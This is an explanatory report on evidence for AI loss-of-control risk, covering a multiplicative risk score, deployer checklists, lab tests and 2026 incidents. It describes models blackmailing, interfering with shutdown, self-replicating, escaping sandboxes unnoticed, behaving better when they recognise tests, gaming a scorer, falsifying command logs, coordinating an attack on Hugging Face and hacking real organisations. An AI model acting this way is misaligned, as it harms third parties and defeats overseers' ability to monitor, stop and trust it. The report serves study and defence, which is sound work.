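They also give a reason to doubt that all three conditions are necessary. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. Misalignment could then trigger it, but so could a malfunction in a system with no tendency to resist anyone. For example, if a thousand agents ran a country's payment systems, a faulty update could make all of them reject every instruction, even if they had always obeyed before. Past good behaviour is therefore a weak argument for wide access, although a malfunction should usually be easier to end than misalignment because the system isn't working against the people trying to repair it.

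### A score that multiplies three factors

Huang and colleagues turn a version of the three conditions into a numerical score. Their factors are misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion (continuing harmful behaviour despite oversight). They divide these factors into 13 aspects, which they measure with 29 tasks.

| Factor | Aspects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the assigned task; self-preservation; power-seeking; favouring AI over people; sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) | 10 |
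| Harm-enabling capability | Acting autonomously; cyberattack skills; knowledge and skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 8 |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness (recognising its circumstances, including whether anyone is monitoring it); sandbagging (hiding what it can do); deception; persuasion; sabotage of oversight | 11 |

Each task gives a result between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more risk. Huang and colleagues average the tasks to get a score for each aspect, and average the aspects to get a score for each factor. They then multiply:

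loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

They multiply the three factors because they think loss of control requires all of them at once. The table shows how multiplying affects the result for a hypothetical model.

| Motive | Capability | Evasion | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

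When evasion rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the product triples, while the average rises by about a third. When evasion is 0, meaning overseers could always catch the model, the product is also 0, but the average would still show a fair amount of risk.

A model with 0.5 on every factor would score 0.125, but this is not a probability of one in eight that it would escape anyone's control. Huang and colleagues tested 13 models, which scored between 0.06 and 0.17. They consider these scores too low to enable loss of control, but they don't say what score would be high enough.

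The risk score is the product of several factors, but each factor is an average of its aspects, which can hide what a supervisor needs to know. A model that scores the maximum of 1 for sabotage and 0 for the other four kinds of evasion gets 0.2 for the factor. So does a model that scores 0.2 on all five, which most people would much rather supervise. Some of the tasks are also debatable. One measure of curiosity is how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, and asking more often raises its risk score. Yet such a question could prevent an agent from attacking the wrong company's servers because of a vague instruction.

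The third factor, monitoring evasion, is also different from opportunity, which consists of the permissions and network connections a model has where it is deployed. Monitoring evasion is a property of the model itself, so the model's overall score stays the same whether a company gives it a test database or the administrator's password.

### Does the score predict anything?

Causing a real loss of control to check a prediction would be unsafe, so Huang and colleagues built simulations. They wrote 20 scenarios, each combining one aspect from every factor, and made 20 variations of each scenario, for 400 cases. In every case, an agent worked in a sealed-off environment while another model, GPT-4.1, monitored it. An agent failed a case only if it carried out the harmful behaviour and the monitor missed it.

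Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, so a straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation (the square of the correlation). For individual scenarios, the score was recalculated from only the three aspects involved. Across all pairings of a model with a scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about 32% of the variation. The score is therefore much better at ranking models than at predicting where a particular model will fail.

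Thirteen models is a small sample. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.84 among 13 independent cases has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95, and these cases aren't fully independent, since five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The sample includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since then.

A more basic limit is that the same researchers designed both the score and the scenarios around the same 13 aspects, which may explain some of the agreement between them. An agent that scores high on deception in one set of tests will probably do well in a simulation built around deception. A harder test would be to calculate the scores first and then compare them with incidents that others recorded in real use. GPT-4.1 was also both the monitor and the judge of whether harm had occurred, and a stronger monitor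 might have changed the failure rates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they need more realistic simulations and that multiplying the factors ignores finer interactions between them.

Even with these limits, the separate factors are informative. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which Huang and colleagues attribute to monitoring evasion. Most models could recognise oversight, but few did much in response. The average score was 0.71 for situational awareness, 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Extended reasoning raised three Qwen models' scores for misaligned motive by 18–33%.

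Knowing a model's weak points also helped make it somewhat safer. Huang and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B on the three motives where it had scored above 0.3, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Its average score on five general ability tests fell only slightly, from 86.2 to 85.7. Retraining it on all five motives reduced failures by the same amount but lowered the average to 83.5. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced the failure rate from 32% to 30% on its own, and to 22% when combined with the targeted retraining. That is a real improvement, but the rate is still too high for a supervisor to relax.

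### Questions for judging a system

An agent is hard to control when the people responsible for it can't reliably notice what it is doing, stop it and repair the damage in time. This depends on the setting as much as on the model, so the questions below are about one agent in one job. They start with the easiest to answer.

1. Who needs to stay in control, and of what? The evidence is a written list of the outcomes that matter and the name of a person with authority to halt the work. For the shop, the list might say that no order may disappear and no customer's address may leave the company. Without such a list, people will argue afterwards about whether anything went wrong.

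2. What can the agent reach, and what can it change? The shop should check the permissions its accounts actually grant, since these may be wider than the ones in the plan. It should also search for passwords that the agent could come across while working. If the agent has only invented orders on a machine with no outside connection, and the machine's isolation has been tested, the shop can reasonably stop here.

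3. What could it do with that access? This takes tests of ability with the same tools and as much time as the agent will have on the job. A time horizon gives a rough idea, but a test of the specific danger is better, such as whether the agent can gain administrator's rights on a copy of the shop's network. Testers should push for the agent's best performance, because a model that made little effort in the test might make more on the job.

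4. How often does it go beyond its instructions, and when? One clean trial is almost worthless. If an agent behaves well in 300 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. At 50 jobs a day, that would be a failure every two days. The trials should include the situations most likely to cause trouble, such as a missing file, a blocked login or a change of orders halfway through. The shop should compare the results with records from real use, in case the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

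5. Would anyone notice in time? The evidence has to come from records the agent cannot edit, because its own account of its work may be wrong. The shop can also run a drill in which a colleague plants harmless violations in the logs. If the engineer finds 12 out of 20, and takes an hour on average, the shop knows roughly what she would miss in a real incident.

6. Can someone stop it without its cooperation? Only a timed drill on the real system will answer this, preferably at an awkward hour. Suppose it takes six minutes to reach the person on call and cancel the agent's credentials, and the agent could delete every order in 40 seconds. Then the off switch won't protect the orders, however well it works, and the shop needs an approval gate in front of the delete command.

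7. Could people undo the damage, and might anything still be running? The shop should restore the database from a backup that the agent can't reach, and time how long that takes. It also needs a complete list of the machines and accounts the agent has used, so that someone can look for copies. Losing the orders for two hours would be a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. A copy of the agent on a machine that nobody could find would be more worrying, even if it had not yet cost the shop anything.

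## What laboratory tests show, and how far they can be trusted

The online shop can find out how often its agent oversteps by giving it a few hundred jobs on a copy of the database. Researchers use much the same method to test whether language models would undermine human control. They build a situation in which a model could blackmail someone, block its own shutdown or copy itself to another machine, then run it many times and count how often the model does so. Some of the counts are alarming, but how much can be inferred from them about ordinary use depends on how the researchers built the situation and, increasingly, on whether the model recognises it as a test.

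### Blackmail, shutdown and replication

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment, gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company, along with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

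The researchers had deliberately closed off milder options, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. Anthropic later reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. Better training may explain this, but the scenario had been public since June 2025, so newer models may also have learned from descriptions of it.

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether AI models would interfere with a shutdown. Its researchers gave models easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the machine would soon shut down. In an early version, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 interfered in 7. The fuller study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), covered 13 models and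 more than 100,000 runs. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, and the highest rate of interference for any model and wording was 97%. In 2026 Palisade repeated the test with Grok 4 controlling a robot dog, and the model prevented the shutdown in three of ten physical trials.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested that the early results came from unclear instructions. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. When they stated that the shutdown did, o3 complied every time. Palisade's later work shows that unclear instructions can't explain every case, because some models still interfered when the instruction was clear. But the rate of interference varied so much with the wording that no single figure describes how strongly a model resists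 shutdown.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested ability instead. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tested models on 20 kinds of task involved in self-replication, such as renting computers and keeping a copy running. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at 15 of the 20 kinds, or 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Allowing ten tries is lenient, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. In a real escape attempt, someone might well notice the first failure.

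Newer models did much better. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research on more than 30 systems, reports that success on replication tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tasks were set in simplified environments, and the models had been instructed to do them. The results are therefore evidence about models' ability to copy themselves, which is one of the three conditions for loss of control, but not about whether they would do so unprompted.

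### An ordinary job with a missing rule

In the blackmail and shutdown experiments, something in the set-up pushed the model towards bad behaviour. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent will overstep during a legitimate job when it has a permitted way to finish and faces no attacker or conflicting goal.

One of their tasks concerns a company whose live software has broken. The agent's job is to prepare a return to an earlier version, then wait for the person in charge of releases to approve it. The researchers varied three things independently:

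- **Pressure:** in half the runs, the instructions stressed urgency, for example an approaching deadline.
- **Weakened constraints:** long jobs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffolding replaces the record with a summary. In half the runs, the summary kept the goal and the progress so far but dropped the rules, such as the need for approval.
- **Opportunity:** in half the runs, a tool for the forbidden step became available partway through.

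All the runs took place in a simulation. A run counted as a violation only if the agent took an unauthorised action that changed something in the simulation, so a forbidden plan or a blocked attempt did not count. A fixed program decided this by checking the simulated systems, regardless of what the agent had written about its work. The main experiment tested five models on six kinds of job under all eight combinations, five times each, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table combines the runs with and without pressure.

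| Were the rules still in the agent's record? | Was the forbidden action available? | Violations in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

Ying and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0% to 55% when agents had both weakened constraints and the opportunity to break them. However, the design guaranteed the two 0% results, because agents without the opportunity couldn't take the action. The informative comparison is among agents that had the opportunity, where weakening the constraints raised the figure from 9.3% to 55%.

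Pressure had a smaller effect. When the rules were missing and the forbidden action was available, pressure raised the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though one of the five models, MiniMax M2.7, broke the rules slightly less often under pressure.

The researchers then tried ten new kinds of job, including refunding customers and suspending accounts, with all three factors present. Agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs, but in none when the researchers repeated those runs with the rules left in the record. A further test showed that summarising alone did not cause the violations. In the four jobs with the highest violation rates, agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none of 100 runs when it kept them.

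No violations in 250 runs is strong evidence, but agents committed 28 violations in the first six jobs even with the rules in full view. Keeping the rules in the record greatly reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

### The model or its setting?

In these results, violations depended on both the model and the setting. Changing the setting lowered the violation rate from 62% to zero with the same models, and models differed widely in identical settings.

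| Model | Violations in the ten new jobs, rules missing |
|---|---|
| HY4 preview | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 92% |

An agent isn't disobeying anyone when it breaks a rule that was left out of the summary it works from. A careful agent would still ask before changing a live system, and HY4 ended 70% of its runs safely, either by staying within its authority or by reporting a problem. Developers can therefore train models to be more cautious when their authority is unclear. The firm running the agent can reduce the risk more quickly by storing the rules where no summary will drop them and withholding the tool until someone has approved its use.

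The study is weaker evidence about agents that read a rule and break it anyway, like the security firm's agent that went to the insurer's server, because most of the violations came from agents that no longer had the rule in their context. Ying and colleagues call every unauthorised effect a "loss of control", but none of these runs meets the International AI Safety Report's definition, since the researchers could end the simulation at any time. The finding still matters for the larger danger the report defines, because if an ordinary summary can erase a limit, an agent doesn't need a hidden goal to start acting outside its instructions.

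### Lessons from ape language

In the 1970s, several teams taught sign language to apes and reported remarkable successes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, which some people took for an invented word. Herbert Terrace, who had run a similar project with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, later studied the recordings and found that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts.

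In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that research on AI "scheming", or covertly pursuing a misaligned goal, is repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on whether apes could learn language.

They object first to relying on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 told a hired worker it had poor eyesight to get help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. A single episode can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or what caused it. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, for example, she might have been naming the water and the bird separately rather than inventing a name for the swan.

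Critics think too many studies lack controls and a clear hypothesis. If a model lies in a scenario built to tempt it, researchers need to know how often it says false things in a similar scenario where it has nothing to gain. Staged scenarios can also suggest the behaviour that researchers then report, for example when the prompt tells the model to reach its goal no matter what.

Finally, they warn against reading human motives into human-like text. Language models learn from writing that includes fiction about machines fighting to survive, so a model that writes about wanting to survive may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Words such as "scheming" and "blackmail" imply intentions that the experiment may not have tested.

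The criticism about controls was fair for much of the early work, but some later studies address it. Ying and colleagues changed one factor at a time, kept the task fixed and counted effects on systems. A language model independently checked the ten new jobs without knowing the program's verdicts, and it agreed with every verdict. Palisade's large number of runs answers the complaint about anecdotes, though not the one about staging.

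People usually defend staged tests by comparing them to crash tests, in which engineers drive cars into walls to learn what happens in a rare accident. The comparison justifies using staged tests to look for weaknesses, but not to estimate how often failures will happen. A 96% blackmail rate in an office scenario designed to produce blackmail doesn't predict how often blackmail will occur elsewhere, just as crashing every car in a test doesn't predict how often cars crash on the road.

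When the concern is what an agent does, it matters less whether the agent is only imitating human writing, because a database deleted by a model playing a villain is still deleted. The explanation still affects predictions, since imitation might stop when the story changes, whereas a stable goal could persist. Researchers can test this by changing the names, style and stakes and checking whether the behaviour continues.

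Even well-designed safety tests may rank the same models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 tests of agents' safety and ran 12 models on four of them. Agreement between the four was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all four put the models in the same order. Four random rankings would average 0.25. The tests cover different things, including obeying harmful requests and falling for planted instructions, so a model could do well on one and badly on another. A company that announces only that its model came first on "a safety test" therefore gives customers very little information about how safe the model is.

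### Nineteen studies, graded

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence from 19 studies on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced a result that would hold outside the laboratory. They answered each question with "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and the majority answer was final.

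A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative. One with mostly "caution" ratings counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one with mostly "reasonable" ratings counted as strong evidence. The studies of each property were then combined.

| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, the most for any property, but often with artificial prompts |
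| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two independent studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow settings, or both |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The best-designed study is evidence against it |

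Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence, and they state that it is not an estimate of probability. Weak evidence is compatible with a high risk or a low one. They don't calculate a combined result because nobody has shown how the eight properties would work together.

All the studies were weakest on whether their results would hold in real use, and none did well on it. This may never change for the most dangerous properties. For example, a fully realistic test of whether a model could escape and survive would require letting it escape, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn regulators against demanding the same standard of evidence for loss of control as for risks with simpler causes.

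The researchers picked studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones, so the collection probably leans towards alarming findings. Even so, they rated none of the properties higher than "weakly plausible". Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so readers might have expected a stronger verdict.

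The review's main limitation is that it covers models only up to mid-2025. For example, Uuk and colleagues found slightly more evidence against models having situational awareness than for it, though they say this verdict depends more than any other on how strict the scoring is. Situational awareness includes recognising a test, and by the end of 2026 that ability had become the biggest obstacle to testing models.

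### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results don't show how it ordinarily behaves.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure is lower because it counts only the cases where awareness of a test was linked to a specific choice the model made. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal workings as well as its words, and found such a link in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. The model therefore considered the possibility of a test much more often than it acted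 on it, though it still acted on it in a large share of transcripts.

The ability to recognize tests seems to grow without anyone aiming for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being in a test 2% of the time at one stage of training meant to improve its capabilities, and more than 20% of the time later in that training. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

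*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can tell records of tests from records of real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model, given one record of each kind, would rate the test as more test-like. Guessing would score 0.5, and four openly published models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Researchers could try to make their tests more realistic, but models are getting better at spotting the difference.

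Several experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. In Anthropic's blackmail study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which removing a model's awareness of the test reliably increased misbehaviour. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), all 20 models became less willing to start a war after learning that the test concerned alignment. The models didn't need a hidden goal or elaborate reasoning about their future training to change their answers.

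Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which models often cheat, stating that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work, and the largest effect comes from a single environment.

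Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

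Some models also treat the people in a test as unreal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied Mythos 5 after it had attacked real people during a cybersecurity test in July. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its belief that it was in a test looks at least partly like an excuse.

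A model's awareness that it is being tested can push a result either way, and experts disagree about particular cases. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator refused to issue a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

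### Less to read

Researchers detect much of this awareness by reading the reasoning that models write before they act, which works only as long as models reason in writing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, find that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

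The Chinese news site ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. If models can reason more without writing it down, a fall in the number that mention being in a test could mean that fewer detect the test, or only that fewer write it down.

AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Anthropic's usual safeguards were switched off for these runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring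 useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

### What a result can still show

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models often pass as well. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous because they would ignore an order to stop in real use, and that a test catches 80 of those 100 if they don't recognise it as a test. Then 920 models pass, of which 20, or about 2%, are dangerous. Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 96% of the time and always behave well when they do. The test catches only about three of them, and nearly 10% of the models that pass are dangerous, compared with 10% before testing. This is the worst case, since recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, but it shows why developers should report how much recognition changes behaviour as well as how often it happens.

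A bad result is usually more informative than a good one. It disproves any claim that a model never does something, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent that attacks whenever it decides that people aren't real is dangerous if it can be wrong about that. But a bad result doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. To estimate that, a firm needs to know how often its own jobs resemble the test. If one job in 1,000 had a missing rule and gave the agent the chance to take a forbidden action, and the agent took it in 55% of those jobs, there would be one violation in about 1,800 jobs. At 50 jobs a day, that would be about one every five weeks.

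Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than single figures. The models Ying and colleagues tested may all have suspected a test, but probably about equally with and without the rules in their record, so suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two conditions. Researchers can check the effect of awareness in the same way, by running a test with and without a cue that reveals it is a test. If the behaviour stays the same, a good result deserves more trust.

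Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem. A model might hold back, but a success is hard to fake, because a model that has copied itself to another machine in a test has shown that it can. Tests of the safeguards are the most dependable, because someone who cuts an agent's network connection learns whether the cut works regardless of what the agent has guessed about its situation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that tests before release are necessary but can't be the centre of any system of control. It recommends that developers release models in stages, monitor them in live use and periodically renew each model's permission to operate, so that a model which behaved well only in the laboratory has less time and less access before somebody notices.

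## What agents did outside their limits in 2026

The largest known case of AI agents acting outside their limits began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Hundreds of the agents in that test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AISI and Anthropic soon found smaller cases in their own tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

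The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet or to the other agents. To let the agents install software, it connected the sandboxes to a package store on its internal network. It also left off many of the safeguards it uses for the public, to measure the models' full ability.

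The isolation had been failing for two months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who led the security response in July did not recognize its significance. On 4 July, heavy use by agents knocked out the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the agents' messages, and restarted the tests.

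Late on 8 July, an agent used the rebuilt store to ask other agents for help. Its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. Other agents found the message and replied. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages in the first three hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

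Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct flag for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the effort did not improve their scores.

An agent with a large budget left took over from the one that had asked for help and divided the work among hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments to get results the others could use, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. When one hesitated, another urged it to keep its commitment because the information "saves hundreds".

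The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped records of earlier attempts at the test would reveal how the scorer worked. They bypassed the restrictions at both companies by combining exposed login details with previously unknown software flaws, and some also falsified parts of their own command logs. On 11 July they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours. By the next morning they had copied private database records and code.

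Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then went back to attacking OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests.

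On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but these refused to process the attackers' commands, so the staff used an openly published model instead. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

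### What the agents were trying to do

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test and had gone to Hugging Face to steal one. But when Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the scorer was the main reason for about 60% and solutions or records of earlier attempts for about 30%. Many gave both reasons, with 97 interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. The researchers did not have time to check the sorting carefully, so the exact split is uncertain. However, the agents already had a way to produce the correct flags, so stealing answers does not explain their actions well on its own.

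Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it"). A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, although the agents around them were breaking into a company. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

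OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to tasks that its models could not solve, which gave agents a reason to look for a way round the test. For 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, none of its models had ever given a correct answer. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents had increased too, which OpenAI thinks was a side effect of teaching agents to work together.

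### Six days on OpenAI's terms

Wijk and colleagues had six days over three visits to OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Agents running on the same model had joined the attack. The researchers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had lied. They did find mistakes in its work, including invented differences between two sets of data, and expect they missed others.

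OpenAI decided which period the researchers could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with them. This scope excluded most of the earlier activity in training, the later break-in at OpenAI's own cluster, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers couldn't experiment on the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis.

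In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The objection is fair, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of it. They write that they knew a harsh report might deter other companies from inviting investigators in. But OpenAI asked them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They estimate that the agents in their final set of transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board in that period, although many transcripts have gaps and the set captures only a little over 90% of that activity. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but their account of the agents' reasons is less so. Information about what happened before and after that period comes mostly from OpenAI.

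### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

On 28 July, security staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests. The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

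Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. Those rates apply only to an unusual test, in which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to complete within its limits. But AISI says agents overstepped even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

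OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations over six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing contractor had left the connection open.

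The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026. It released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to. Anthropic found this pattern encouraging, but three incidents involving different tasks are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

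The search also missed a fourth break-in, which took place in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported it in September. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. None of the affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed the break-ins themselves.

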